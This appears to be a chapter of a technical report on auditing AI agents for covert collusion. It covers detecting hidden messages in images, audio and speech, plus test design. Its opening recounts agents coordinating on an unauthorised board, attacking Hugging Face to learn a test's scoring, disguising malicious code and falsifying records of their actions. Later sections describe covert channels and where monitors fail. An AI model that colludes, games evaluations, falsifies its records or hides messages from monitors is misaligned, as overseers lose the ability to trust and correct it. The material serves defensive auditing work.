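According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 50 agents were posting on the board within a few hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test's scoring program worked. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may partly explain why they started using the board so readily.

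This channel was unauthorised, but it was not steganography because the agents did not disguise their messages as anything else. They labelled their posts with words such as "HELP" and "ANSWER" and posted files in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, which writes any file as letters, digits and a few symbols.

Wijk and colleagues do not report any disguised messages between agents. This is some evidence that there were none, because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and an agent planning a secret code would probably have mentioned it there. But it is far from conclusive, because they ran twelve searches of the transcripts and none was specifically for hidden messages. In one, they looked for communication outside the main board and found it in several other places. In another, they looked for attempts to deceive people. Working with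 an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the 18.8 million other entries in the same part of the store and concluded that these did not look like intentional communication.

The investigators could have missed something. They identified 5,855 files on the board and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer. They listed 28 files in a format that a common encryption program produces, so these may have been encrypted. The investigators also delegated most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, and could not rule out that these reading agents had misled them. In an early search for deception, they missed that agents had falsified records of their own actions. In a later search, they found this in at least 96 transcripts.

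The closest any agent came to disguise was submitting malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under the title "Draft: CI diagnostics", which made it look like routine maintenance. The title hid the code's purpose from outsiders, and no other agent needed to decode it.

The lack of steganography fits the incentives described in the first section, where agents hide messages only from a monitor they want to keep unaware. The agents on the board worried a great deal about an automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to evade people. These findings do not show that the same agents would have communicated openly if they had expected someone to read the board.

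Evidence from the board also somewhat supports the same-model advantage that Carmeli and colleagues measured. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal OpenAI model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too brief to make sense without more context. They suggest the agents may have had that context because they were similar models working on similar tasks.

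### Designing a test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the purchasing agent can reveal its price ceiling to the sales agent. With four equally likely price ranges, blind guessing is right 25% of the time. The baseline may be higher, because the permitted order figures can also narrow the range. To measure it, the auditor can have the purchasing agent write its messages without knowing the ceiling and see how often the sales agent guesses correctly. Only accuracy above that level is evidence of a leak.

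The number of rounds determines how small a leak the test can find. With a baseline of 25% and 300 rounds, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and luck alone would produce a score above 30% in roughly one test in 40. A receiver that scores 30% gains about 0.009 bits per message, which is hard to distinguish from luck in 300 rounds but could add up to 9 bits over 1,000 messages. Testing many pairs also makes false positives more likely. With 20 pairs and no leaks, the chance that at least one pair exceeds 30% is about 40%, so the auditor should repeat any positive result with fresh rounds.

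The test also needs an uninformed overseer, which should be the same model as the receiver and have the same public information but no code or shared history. The difference between the receiver's score and the overseer's measures how private the communication is, much like the comparison Anwar and colleagues propose. The next table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination.

| Receiver's score | Overseer's score | Most likely explanation |
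|---|---|---|
| Above baseline | Near baseline | The agents share a private convention |
| Above baseline | Equally high | The messages reveal the secret to any attentive reader |
| Near baseline | Near baseline | The test found no working channel |
| Near baseline | Above baseline | The messages leak, but this receiver failed to use the leak |

A second overseer that is told a code may be in use would be useful. Carmeli and colleagues' overseer read every message as ordinary language, which is a fair model of routine monitoring but not of an investigation. To avoid the errors that Tailor and colleagues found, the auditor should also save the sender's messages and try several strong models as receivers, with and without hints.

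Pairing different models can help the auditor find out where a convention comes from. If two copies of one model succeed but the score drops sharply when a different model replaces the receiver, the convention probably comes from the copies' shared training. Using agents from different developers would then reduce the risk, provided that they cannot exchange a code. The auditor should test each pair in both directions, because the score can depend on which model sends. In the game with photographs, a Pixtral sender and a Qwen2-VL receiver scored 81% with a shared code, but only 22% with the roles reversed.

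Finally, the auditor should run the test with and without an instruction to collude. The prompted runs establish that the agents can collude and that the test can detect it. Without them, a lack of collusion in the unprompted runs could mean the agents were either unwilling or unable to collude. The unprompted runs must still give the agents something to gain from colluding, or there would be no reason to expect it.

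Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for undisguised collusion in *Colosseum*. They gave groups of agents a common task, such as allocating software repairs or hospital transfers, and let two of the agents talk on a channel the others could not see. Most of the nineteen models tested showed some tendency to collude even when nobody had suggested it. Because the agents did not have to hide anything inside ordinary messages, the result concerns their willingness to collude and not their skill at steganography.

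Such a test needs a careful definition of collusion. In one of the unprompted exchanges that Nakamura and colleagues print, an agent claims a job and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicated work, which sounds like ordinary cooperation. They therefore also measured how much the agents' actions reduced the group's result. Agents often planned in their messages to collude but then chose actions that did not carry out the plan. Mistakes can also lower the group's result, so an auditor should compare it with runs of the same task with the private channel closed.

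Small tests can miss rare behaviour. If none of 300 unprompted runs shows hidden coordination, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 200 cases at a company that runs 20,000 agents. Small tests also miss how coordination spreads. The Hugging Face board grew from one agent's request for help, and if only one agent in 10,000 would make such a request, a test with 300 agents has a 3% chance of including one. Agents were far more likely to join in than to start, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the time the attack began took part. An auditor can test how readily agents join in by posting the first message and counting how many reply.

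## Examining images for hidden messages

An auditor who suspects that two agents are coordinating can examine the images they have exchanged. Hiding a message in an image slightly changes the numbers that encode the image, and a detector measures these changes. Detectors work very well when the message is long and they have been trained on similar images, but they often fail when the message is short or the images come from an unfamiliar source.

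### How an image stores colour

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has three numbers from 0 to 255 for the amounts of red, green and blue. A computer stores each number as eight binary digits. Changing the last digit changes the number by 1, for example from 10110100 (180) to 10110101 (181). The eye can't see such a small difference in color, and a photograph already contains random variation of about this size from the camera's sensor. A sender can therefore hide a message in these last digits, the low-order bits listed earlier as a channel.

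JPEG files, the usual format for photographs, store colour differently. The software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It saves the strength of each pattern as a rounded number called a coefficient, and many of these round to zero. Hiding methods for JPEG slightly change the coefficients. Researchers usually give the size of the hidden message, the payload, in bits per non-zero coefficient, not counting the coefficients for flat tones. If an image has 50,000 such coefficients, a payload of 0.4 means 20,000 hidden bits, or about 2,500 characters of text.

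### The chi-square test

*Attacks on Steganographic Systems* (Westfeld and Pfitzmann, 2000) introduced a test that needs only a count of how often each colour value occurs. Replacing the last binary digit can turn 180 into 181 or 181 into 180, but it can't turn either into any other value, so the values form fixed pairs. A message usually contains about as many 0s as 1s, especially if the sender encrypted it, so hiding one makes the two values in each pair about equally common, whereas in an ordinary image their counts usually differ.

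If a and b are the counts for the two values in a pair, one version of the test adds up

χ² = Σ (a − b)² / (a + b)

over all the pairs. The table works this out for four pairs in an invented image, before and after a message has replaced every last digit.

| Pair of values | Counts before | Contribution | Counts after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 101 | 130 and 70 | 18.0 | 104 and 96 | 0.32 |
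| 102 and 103 | 90 and 60 | 6.0 | 72 and 78 | 0.24 |
| 104 and 105 | 45 and 55 | 1.0 | 53 and 47 | 0.36 |
| 106 and 107 | 20 and 30 | 2.0 | 27 and 23 | 0.32 |
| Total | 500 pixels | 27.0 | 500 pixels | 1.24 |

If the two values in every pair were equally likely, each pair would contribute about 1 on average, for a total of about 4. Chance would then produce a total of 27 or more only about once in 50,000 tries, so the first image almost certainly doesn't have a message filling it. A total of 1.24 or more would occur 87% of the time, so the second image's low total is suspicious because it fits the pattern that a message leaves. The difference is clearer with more pixels. With 50,000 pixels in the same proportions, the clean image would score 2,700, while an image filled with a message would still score about 4.

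The test works best when the message fills the image or the auditor knows where it starts. A message scattered over a tenth of the pixels narrows the gap between a and b by only a tenth. The total in the example would fall from 27 to about 22, which would still suggest that the image has no hidden message. The test also detects only messages that replace last digits, and many newer methods leave different traces.

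### Noise residuals

A more general approach is to remove the picture and examine what remains. The detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours and subtracts the prediction from the actual value, which leaves a number called a noise residual. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, use a well-known filter that multiplies a pixel and its eight neighbours by these weights, adds up the results and divides by 4:

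| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |

The weights add up to zero, so the residual is 0 in a patch where all nine values are 180. If a hidden bit raises the middle value to 181, the residual becomes −1. A change of 1 is tiny compared with 180, but it is easy to see next to zeros.

Photographs are naturally noisy, so one unusual residual is weak evidence of a hidden message. Detectors of this type instead count how often each combination of neighbouring residuals occurs across the image. A simple classifier then learns from images with and without hidden messages which counts change when a message is added.

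These features can be very effective against large payloads. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography*, Mallet and Bas (2026) tested five methods that hide one picture inside another of the same size. They used each method to make 2,500 carriers from photographs in COCO, a large public collection. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time for four methods and 80% of the time for the fifth. A much simpler detector, which summarised each image in eight numbers, was right 62% to 85% of the time.

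### Trained neural detectors

The strongest current detectors are neural networks. According to *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025), they usually begin with a filter like the one above, which amplifies the traces of hiding, and then learn from examples which patterns indicate a hidden message. Their designers therefore don't have to decide in advance what to count.

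*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such networks with a detector based on hand-designed residual features. It tested them on seven methods for hiding a picture and five for hiding a written instruction, which can take thousands of bits. The covers came from ALASKA#2, a varied set of photographs made for steganalysis research, and DIV2K, a set of high-quality photographs. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines missed carriers and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. Half of the test images were carriers, so a detector that flagged everything would score 0.67.

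| Hidden content | Covers | Residual features | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture | ALASKA#2 | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| A picture | DIV2K | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| A written instruction | ALASKA#2 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| A written instruction | DIV2K | 0.60 | 0.97 |

The networks detected hidden messages even in images that looked natural. DeepMIH, the least visible method, changed each colour value in ALASKA#2 photographs by only about 1.3 on average, yet the best network scored 0.999 against it. The networks are also fast. One takes about 1.5 milliseconds per image, so it could scan 100,000 images in two and a half minutes.

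The two studies disagree about how well residual features work against DeepMIH. Mallet and Bas's classifier was right 99.9% of the time, while the one Sun and colleagues tested scored 0.59, lower than it would have scored by flagging every image. The studies used different classifiers and different photographs. COCO's photographs are JPEG files, and the regular traces that JPEG leaves may have made later changes easier to detect. An auditor can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for another set of images.

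All these rates are also for large payloads, whereas the purchasing agent's price signal takes only 2 bits. Hiding 2 bits in the last digits of a 1024 by 1024 image changes on average one of its 3.1 million colour values. If the agent signals through the chart's colour scheme instead, these detectors would find nothing, because they look for altered pixels and a chart drawn in green doesn't have any.

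### Images from an unfamiliar source

A detector's accuracy can collapse on images from a source it did not train on, a problem called cover-source mismatch. This happens because noise differs between sources. A camera's sensor adds noise to each pixel independently, but software then denoises, sharpens and compresses the picture, which correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels. Abecidan and colleagues show that denoising tends to give neighbouring residuals the same sign, while sharpening tends to give them opposite signs. A detector trained on sharpened photographs learns to separate sharpened covers from sharpened carriers, so it may classify all denoised photographs as covers, or all as carriers.

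Abecidan and colleagues measured the effect by hiding messages in photographs by three Flickr users, using a large payload of 1 bit per non-zero coefficient. Detectors trained on the same user's photographs were wrong 1% to 3% of the time. Detectors trained on other photographs with the same compression settings were wrong 33% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Sun and colleagues found even larger drops. For one method of hiding pictures, a network that scored 0.99 on ALASKA#2 scored 0.03 on DIV2K, which means it caught at most about 3% of the carriers. The networks could still recognise traces of some other methods in the new photographs. Changing the hiding method could lower scores just as much. The same type of network, trained on one method, scored 0.98 against that method and 0.01 against two others. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible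 Image Hiding* (2026) also found that leading detectors did no better than guessing on unfamiliar images. The paper's own detector did better, with at least 76.55% accuracy across several types of hiding method, but it would still make too many errors for routine scanning.

AI-generated images are another unfamiliar source for detectors trained on photographs. Their noise doesn't come from a sensor, and Klier and Baier (2026) found that most of it doesn't behave like a separate layer added to the picture, contrary to what earlier work had assumed. *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* tested many image generators and concluded that a sender can significantly exploit the mismatch between generated images and a detector's training data, though defenders can reduce it.

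In the master's thesis *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*, Pristauz-Telsnigg hid 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient in 10,000 images from each of four generators, using two hiding methods and three levels of JPEG quality. Detectors trained on ALASKA photographs were wrong about 11% to 49% of the time on the generated images. They were also wrong 26% to 47% of the time on ALASKA photographs, so the generators can't explain all of the errors. Higher JPEG quality made detection harder for images from every source.

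Further training on AI-generated images lowered the error rate considerably, to between 0.6% and 18% when the test images came from the generator used in training. The rate was often much higher on images from other generators. At the highest JPEG quality, for example, one detector was wrong 5% of the time on images from PixArt Alpha, the generator it had trained on, and 33% of the time on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. These error rates are probably underestimates, because Pristauz-Telsnigg chose each alarm threshold after seeing the correct answers, and the test images seem to include some that the detectors had trained on.

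An auditor of AI agents has an advantage over someone scanning the internet, because the company usually knows which software makes its agents' images. The auditor can run that software, hide random messages in half of the images and train a detector to tell the two halves apart. Computer-drawn charts may be especially easy to check. If the software saves them without lossy compression, the inside of each bar is exactly one colour, so the residuals there are all zero in a clean image and any altered digit stands out.

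When the auditor doesn't know how an agent made its images, a small sample may be enough to improve the detector. Abecidan and colleagues used 500 unlabelled images from each of three Flickr users to estimate how the user had processed them, then trained detectors on photographs processed the same way. For two of the users, the remaining mismatch between the training photographs and the user's images added 6 to 9 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 30 to 37 points before. For the third, it still added 24 to 27 points.

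An auditor can also check whether a detector suits a set of images without knowing which ones contain hidden messages. The auditor hides a further message in each image and runs the detector again. A suitable detector should rate each image at least as suspicious as before. Pristauz-Telsnigg applied a check of this kind that produces a reliability score, where 0.5 means no better than guessing. In the experiments with photograph-trained detectors, the lowest error rate, 11%, coincided with the highest score, 0.75. Most of the other scores were close to 0.5, which could have warned an auditor before they relied on the detector.

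### Agents that share an image autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. Many image generators work on the latent representation because it is smaller. A typical autoencoder reduces the 786,432 colour values of a 512 by 512 pixel image to 16,384 numbers.

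*When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang, 2026) examines whether two agents with the same autoencoder could use it to hide messages. The sender slightly changes some numbers in an image's latent representation and decodes the result into an ordinary-looking image. The receiver encodes that image again and reads the message from the changes that survive. The agents agree in advance where to look by sharing a random seed, which acts as their key. As with CycleGAN, the hidden signal is too faint for people to notice, but here the researchers designed it. They showed that the channel can work but did not test whether agents would discover it or choose to use it.

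The tests of this channel used three sets of images: CIFAR-10 (very small pictures), Caltech101, and 1,000 ImageNet-style images. With each of three autoencoders, the receiver recovered more than 97% of the bits correctly. By the formula in the section on capacity, that is at least 0.81 bits of information per bit sent. Stronger signals also survived common changes such as JPEG compression and resizing. Giving the two agents slightly different versions of an autoencoder would not reliably close the channel, because recovery between compatible versions was 99% to 100%.

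Detection depended heavily on what the monitor had access to. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* compares seven detectors with four levels of access. Monitors given only the pixels did little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.61. Monitors that also had a reference to compare the image with reached 1.00.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.61 catches only about 3% of carriers at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if its scores for covers and carriers follow bell curves of equal width. In the AUROC of 1.00, rounding could hide a small overlap between the scores that would matter in a scan of many thousands of images. Ge-Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many carriers a monitor catches at a stated false-alarm rate, along with what information the monitor had.

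### When an auditor can have a reference

A reference is the clean image the sender would have sent if it had hidden nothing. With an exact copy of the reference, the auditor can subtract it from the image that was sent and see every altered pixel. This removes most of the mismatch problem, because the detector no longer has to estimate the clean image's noise.

Whether an auditor can get a reference depends on where the image came from:

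- If the agent forwarded an existing file, such as a product photograph from the company's catalogue, the auditor can compare it with the original.
- If the agent drew a chart, the auditor can draw it again from the same data and settings, using the same version of the software.
- If the agent used an image generator, the auditor needs the model version, the prompt, the random seed and all the other settings. Small differences between processors can still change some of the pixels, so the auditor should first measure how much innocent reruns differ.
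- If the image came from a camera or another company, the auditor usually has no reference unless a trusted program saved the image before the agent could alter it.

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (2025) notes that defenders typically have no clean original when a sender generates an image from scratch. This applies to an outsider who receives only the image, but a company that runs the image generator can keep the records it needs to recreate the image, provided that the agent can't edit those records.

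A rerun will not expose a signal in the settings. If the agent chose a green colour scheme to indicate a price range, the redrawn chart will also be green and the two images will match. An agent that picks its own random seed can hide a signal in that choice in the same way. The company should therefore fix these settings or let a trusted program choose them.

Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang argue in *Round-Trip Latent Geometry in Diffusion VAEs Enables Covert Channels* that detecting this kind of channel requires monitoring latent representations as well as pixels. This is most relevant when no exact copy is available. A monitor could encode each image with the autoencoder it suspects the agents are using, but the researchers found that how well the signal survives varies greatly with the image's content and where the changes are made. Without the agents' seed or a clean image for comparison, the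 monitor might struggle to separate the signal from that variation.

### Why most alarms are false

Images with hidden messages are probably rare, so even a good detector's alarms are hard to interpret. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 images carry messages. A detector that catches 95% of such images will find 9.5 of them on average. If it also wrongly flags 1% of images without messages, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. The auditor will receive about 1,010 alarms in total, and under 1% of them will be true.

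In general, if a fraction r of images are carriers, and the detector has sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, then

share of alarms that are true = s r / [s r + f (1 − r)]

For half of the alarms to be true in this example, f would have to be about 1 in 10,500. To be reasonably confident that a detector is this good, an auditor would need to run it on more than 31,000 innocent images without a false alarm. Tests in which half of the images are carriers, like those by Mallet and Bas and by Sun and colleagues, provide little evidence of how well a detector performs when carriers are this rare.

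In *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet*, Provos and Honeyman (2001) analysed two million images from eBay auctions and found no hidden messages. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scan of that size would flag about 20,000 images that contained no message. To check whether a suspicious image contained a message, their system tried to extract it by guessing passwords from a dictionary.

A second detector can reduce alarms if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, it would cut the 1,010 alarms to about 19, of which 9 would be true. But two detectors trained on similar photographs would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

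Judging senders often makes more sense than judging individual images. *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2023) takes this approach. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 images. If all are innocent, the detector should raise about 10 alarms, and rarely more than 20. If 50 are carriers, it should raise about 57. To interpret the count, the auditor needs to know the false-alarm rate for the kind of image the agent sends. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of charts, an innocent agent that sends 1,000 charts will also trigger about 50 alarms. The auditor should therefore compare the agent with others doing the same job, or with the same software running without the agent. Counting alarms will miss an agent that hides a message in only one of 1,000 images.

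An alarm should lead to an investigation, but it does not prove collusion. The investigator can look for a clean reference, and can sometimes read the hidden content. *Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) found that a decoder from one independently trained hiding model could extract pictures hidden by all the other models tested. Mallet and Bas point out that most methods in one widely used class for hiding pictures have no secret key, so anyone who knows the method may be able to reverse it. If an agent encrypted its message before hiding it, the investigator would recover only unreadable bits, though their presence would still need explaining.

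A scan that raises no alarms is useful evidence against bulk data theft through images if the detector has found test messages that the auditor planted in images like the agent's own. It is very weak evidence against a signal of only a few bits. According to the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, some schemes that hide messages in the output of generative models are undetectable even in theory. A company that can't obtain reference images may do better to requantise every image (round its colour values more coarsely) than to rely on scanning.

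## Examining audio and speech

A recording can hide a message in changes too faint to hear, much as an image can hide one in its low-order bits. Speech can also carry a message in audible features such as pauses, pitch or emphasis. An auditor who keeps only the transcripts of agents' calls cannot check for either kind of message.

### Where a recording has room

A computer stores sound by measuring the air pressure at a microphone thousands of times a second and saving each measurement, or sample, as a whole number. Speech systems often take 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz). A sample usually has 16 binary digits, so it can take 65,536 values. Changing the last digit makes a difference too quiet to hear. The chi-square test from the previous section also works on these last digits, but it needs a long recording because the samples are spread over so many values.

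Agents can also hide data at frequencies above about 20 kHz, which humans can't hear. A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a 16 kHz file can't contain ultrasound, but a 48 kHz file can hold frequencies up to 24 kHz. An auditor can check for ultrasound by plotting the file's spectrum, which shows the strength of each frequency. Metere added data tones at 21.5 and 22.5 kHz to a musical chord. The tones were inaudible but showed up as two tall peaks in the spectrum.

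Loud sounds also mask quieter ones. In the same recording, Metere placed a 5 kHz tone at a thousandth of the loudest note's amplitude. The tone was visible in the spectrum because the chord had only three notes, but speech has energy at many frequencies and could cover it. A sender can also scatter tiny changes over the loudest moments of speech, which leaves no peak in the spectrum.

Messages can also be hidden in a sound's phase. Any sound is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and a wave's phase is its position in its cycle at a given moment. People barely notice absolute phase. *An Improved Phase Coding Audio Steganography Algorithm* (Yang, 2024) describes a scheme that sets the phase of certain waves to one value for a 0 and to the opposite value for a 1. Yang also wrote a simple test that measures the share of a recording's segments with a phase very close to either value. The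 share was 0.9% in a clean recording and 79% in one with a message. After trying 25 combinations of segment length and frequency, the test found the right one, and Yang could then read the whole message. This was easy because the scheme always uses the same positions, and the trace would be much harder to find if the positions were secret.

Finally, a sender can add a faint echo, with one delay for a 0 and another for a 1. An echo puts evenly spaced ripples in the spectrum, 1,000 Hz apart for a delay of one millisecond. Real rooms cause echoes too, but their delays don't keep switching between two values.

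No single test covers all of these hiding places, so forensic tools combine several. *StegoHound* (2023) examines WAV and MP3 files with statistical tests, plots of the spectrum over time and a check of the low-order bits.

### How well detectors work

Neural detectors for audio work much like those for images. In *FGAS*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared three public detectors on 3,000 one-second clips from each of four collections of speech and other audio. The table gives one neural network's error rates for two of four conventional hiding methods, the easiest and the hardest to detect. The clips are from TIMIT, a collection of sentences read aloud by many speakers. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

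| Hidden bits per second | Easiest method to detect | Hardest method to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 42% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 24% | 47% |
| 16,000 | 15% | 44% |

The other two detectors did about as badly. Yan and colleagues were promoting a rival hiding method, so they had little reason to make these four methods look hard to detect. Even the smallest payload in the table is 800 times as large as the purchasing agent's 2-bit price signal.

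Detectors do better on phone and internet calls, where the software compresses speech heavily. A typical call format, G.729, describes each hundredth of a second partly by choosing entries from fixed codebooks of speech sounds. A sender can hide bits in the choice between entries that sound nearly the same. Speech changes slowly, so the entries for neighbouring moments are normally related, and hiding data weakens that relationship. *Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (2025) reports a detector that looks for this change in English and Chinese speech. The detector was right about 95% of the time on ten-second clips in which a fifth of the available positions held hidden data, or about 600 bits per clip if each position holds one bit.

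A detector's average accuracy can obscure large differences between hiding methods. In *DASM*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on four ways of hiding data in voice calls. Its average accuracy was 93% at an embedding rate of 0.5 (roughly, with half of the available positions in use) and 78% at a rate of 0.1. At the lower rate, it scored 99.8% and 97% against two of the methods but only 63% and 52% against the others. The method it missed most often alters the numbers that describe the speaker's pitch. An older detector they also tested, designed for one of the four methods, scored 92% against that method at the higher rate but 48% to 51% against the rest. Image detectors similarly failed on unfamiliar hiding methods.

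A detector can also score well by relying on the wrong evidence. In *Evaluating Multimodal Steganalysis for Split-Payload Audiovisual Steganography*, Paudel, Jha and Parakh (2026) hid part of each message in the sound and part in the picture of short videos of actors from the RAVDESS collection. A detector that received only the sound, with 0.08 hidden bits per sample, did no better than guessing. One that received both sound and picture was right 93.6% of the time. Its score was still 93.5% when the researchers replaced the sound with silence, but fell to 50% when they blanked the picture. All 153 videos with hidden data that it missed showed the same one of the three test actors, so it may have learned something about the actors' appearance instead of the hidden data. It would be wise for anyone who relies on a combined detector to repeat this blanking test on their own recordings.

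### What compression does to the message and the evidence

MP3 compression discards detail that people are unlikely to hear, and many of these methods hide their data in that detail. Yan and colleagues compressed recordings at five MP3 settings, from 16 to 256 kilobits per second. With the four conventional methods, the receiver then got about half of the hidden bits right, the same as guessing. Yang's phase scheme failed in the same way, and also when the recording was converted to a lower sampling rate and back.

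An auditor should examine the same file that the receiving agent got. If the agents exchange uncompressed recordings but the company archives them as MP3s, the archive may hold no trace of a message that the receiver read.

But compression doesn't remove every hidden message. Yan and colleagues also tested a method designed to survive it, and the receiver got 66% to 90% of the bits right after MP3 compression. Messages hidden in AI-generated audio can survive compression with fewer errors. *PRoADS* (2026) reports error rates of 0.1% to 0.2% after MP3 or AAC compression.

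An auditor can test an MP3 for a hidden message by compressing it again. *Spec-ResNet* (2019) describes earlier detectors that compare the file's statistics before and after this second compression. The new copy is a rough substitute for a message-free version of the file, which the auditor doesn't have.

### What a voice adds to the words

Suppose the purchasing agent phones the sales agent and reads out an order for four parts. It can signal which range its price ceiling is in by stressing one of the four. Ten pauses, each short or long, could convey another 10 bits, and a choice among eight synthetic voices could convey 3 more. The detectors described so far would probably find nothing, as with the chart's colour scheme.

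The sales agent can use such a signal only if it receives more than the words. Some voice agents convert speech to text and pass only the text to a language model, so the model gets no information about where the stress fell. Others give the model the speech itself, encoded as a series of numbers called tokens.

*Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems turn speech into tokens. A neural network summarises a short stretch of sound as a list of numbers, finds the closest entry in a codebook and records that entry's position as a token. Many systems then subtract the entry from the original list and look up what remains in another codebook, so each further token adds finer detail. The Mimi system uses eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each and handles 12.5 stretches per second of audio. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so Mimi produces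 12.5 × 8 × 11 = 1,100 bits per second.

| Form of the speech | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed recording (24 kHz, 16 digits per sample) | 384,000 |
| Mimi tokens | 1,100 |
| Transcript | about 15 |

The last figure assumes 150 words a minute, six characters per word including the space, and 1 bit per character. On that estimate, a transcript keeps little more than 1% of the information a model receives through Mimi. Much of the rest describes the speaker's voice, background noise and other details that an agent may not be able to control, but there is still plenty of room for a 2-bit signal.

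Tokens like Mimi's, which a decoder can turn back into sound, are called acoustic tokens. Semantic tokens are designed to keep the words and drop the rest, but they don't do this perfectly. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) raised the pitch or loudness of single words in TIMIT recordings and counted how many tokens changed. Some models' tokens changed more when one word stood out than when the whole sentence was equally emphasised. The researchers did not test duration, because many systems merge repeated tokens and so lose that information. An agent with such a system might notice a stressed word but miss a long pause. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of tokens the receiver uses to decide which of these signals matter.

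### Comparing a recording with its transcript

To find signals in the delivery, the auditor can use speech recognition software to match each word of the transcript to its place in the recording, then measure the pauses, pitch and loudness. The next step is to have the agent's own voice software speak the transcript again with standard settings (re-synthesis) and compare the result with the original. Synthetic voices often vary at random, so the auditor needs many repetitions to learn how much two recordings differ when neither has a hidden message. If the agent sends instructions to a separate speech program, checking that program's log is simpler and more reliable, because it will list any pause or emphasis the agent requested.

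A stress pattern that follows a secret over many calls is much stronger evidence than one oddly stressed word. Suppose the auditor compares ten calls and finds that the position of the stressed part always corresponds to the range of the price ceiling. If each of the four positions is equally likely on every call, one particular code would fit all ten calls by chance about once in a million times. The auditor doesn't know the code in advance, but even allowing for all 24 ways to match four positions to four ranges, the chance that any of them would fit is only about 1 in 44,000.

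Re-synthesizing speech from its transcript keeps only the words. Passing the recording through a neural codec (a system like Mimi that encodes speech as tokens and decodes it again) is much less thorough at removing hidden messages. *NeuMark-Native* (2026) describes a speech generator that writes a watermark, a hidden mark identifying the speech as synthetic, into its own tokens. The watermark held up well when other software encoded and decoded the speech again, so a secret message might too.

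### GibberLink and other data played as sound

Voice agents can also communicate without words. At a hackathon in London in 2025, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated GibberLink, in which two agents begin a phone call in English and then switch to electronic chirps. GibberLink is an open format designed by people, and its code is public, although videos of it spread widely as an example of a secret AI language. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, the developers gave each agent a tool for switching and told it to use the tool only once it had realised that the other party was an AI and both had agreed to switch. *Gibberlink*, a page by ElevenLabs, whose voice agents took part, notes that people can hear the sound but only machines understand it.

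GibberLink encodes its data with ggwave, a free program that can also decode a recording of the call. An auditor who hears chirps should therefore decode them and read the result like any other message. Ggwave can also send data inaudibly, so a recording without chirps may still contain a message. *Evaluating Acoustic Data Transmission Schemes for Ad-Hoc Communication Between Nearby Smart Devices* (Putz et al., 2026) tested both an audible and an inaudible version. Running ggwave's decoder on every recording would find messages in its standard formats, but not data in a private format.

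Data is harder to detect when it sounds like ordinary audio. Turning data into pitch, loudness or rhythm is called sonification, and scientists use it to listen for patterns in measurements. If a sender can choose any of eight notes, each note holds 3 bits, so a five-note notification chime can hold 15 bits. The chime is then both music and data, so a classifier that must label it as one or the other has no clearly correct label.

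Metere argues that a careful sender could match whatever statistical pattern the classifier looks for, and that false alarms on real music would make such a classifier unusable. Metere did not build a classifier to test this. The argument is convincing for music, which varies enormously, but less so for a hotel-booking agent, which has little reason to play tunes. There, the auditor can ask why the agent sent the sound at all. If the chime is supposed to be a standard one, comparing it with the original file will expose any change. Metere proposes filtering any audio that lacks a trusted signature, which a later section covers.

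### Evidence from speech agents

Human researchers built all the hidden audio channels in this section in the laboratory. They chose the hiding methods, wrote the software and embedded the messages, and Metere also wrote the programs that decoded them. No published study appears to show speech agents secretly coordinating through sound, either when asked to or unprompted. Chu's survey of attacks on AI agents discusses hidden collusion through messages in ordinary language, and the experiments on private codes described earlier used images and text.

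This probably reflects a lack of testing more than a lack of ability. Adapting the guessing game with ten images would provide some evidence. The sender would read the same sentence aloud in every round and could vary only how it spoke, and the receiver would try to pick the target image. A score clearly above 10% would mean information was passing outside the words. As a control, the experimenters could have a standard voice read the sentence instead, which should bring the score back to 10%.

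## Examining text, and the limit on what inspecting any message can show

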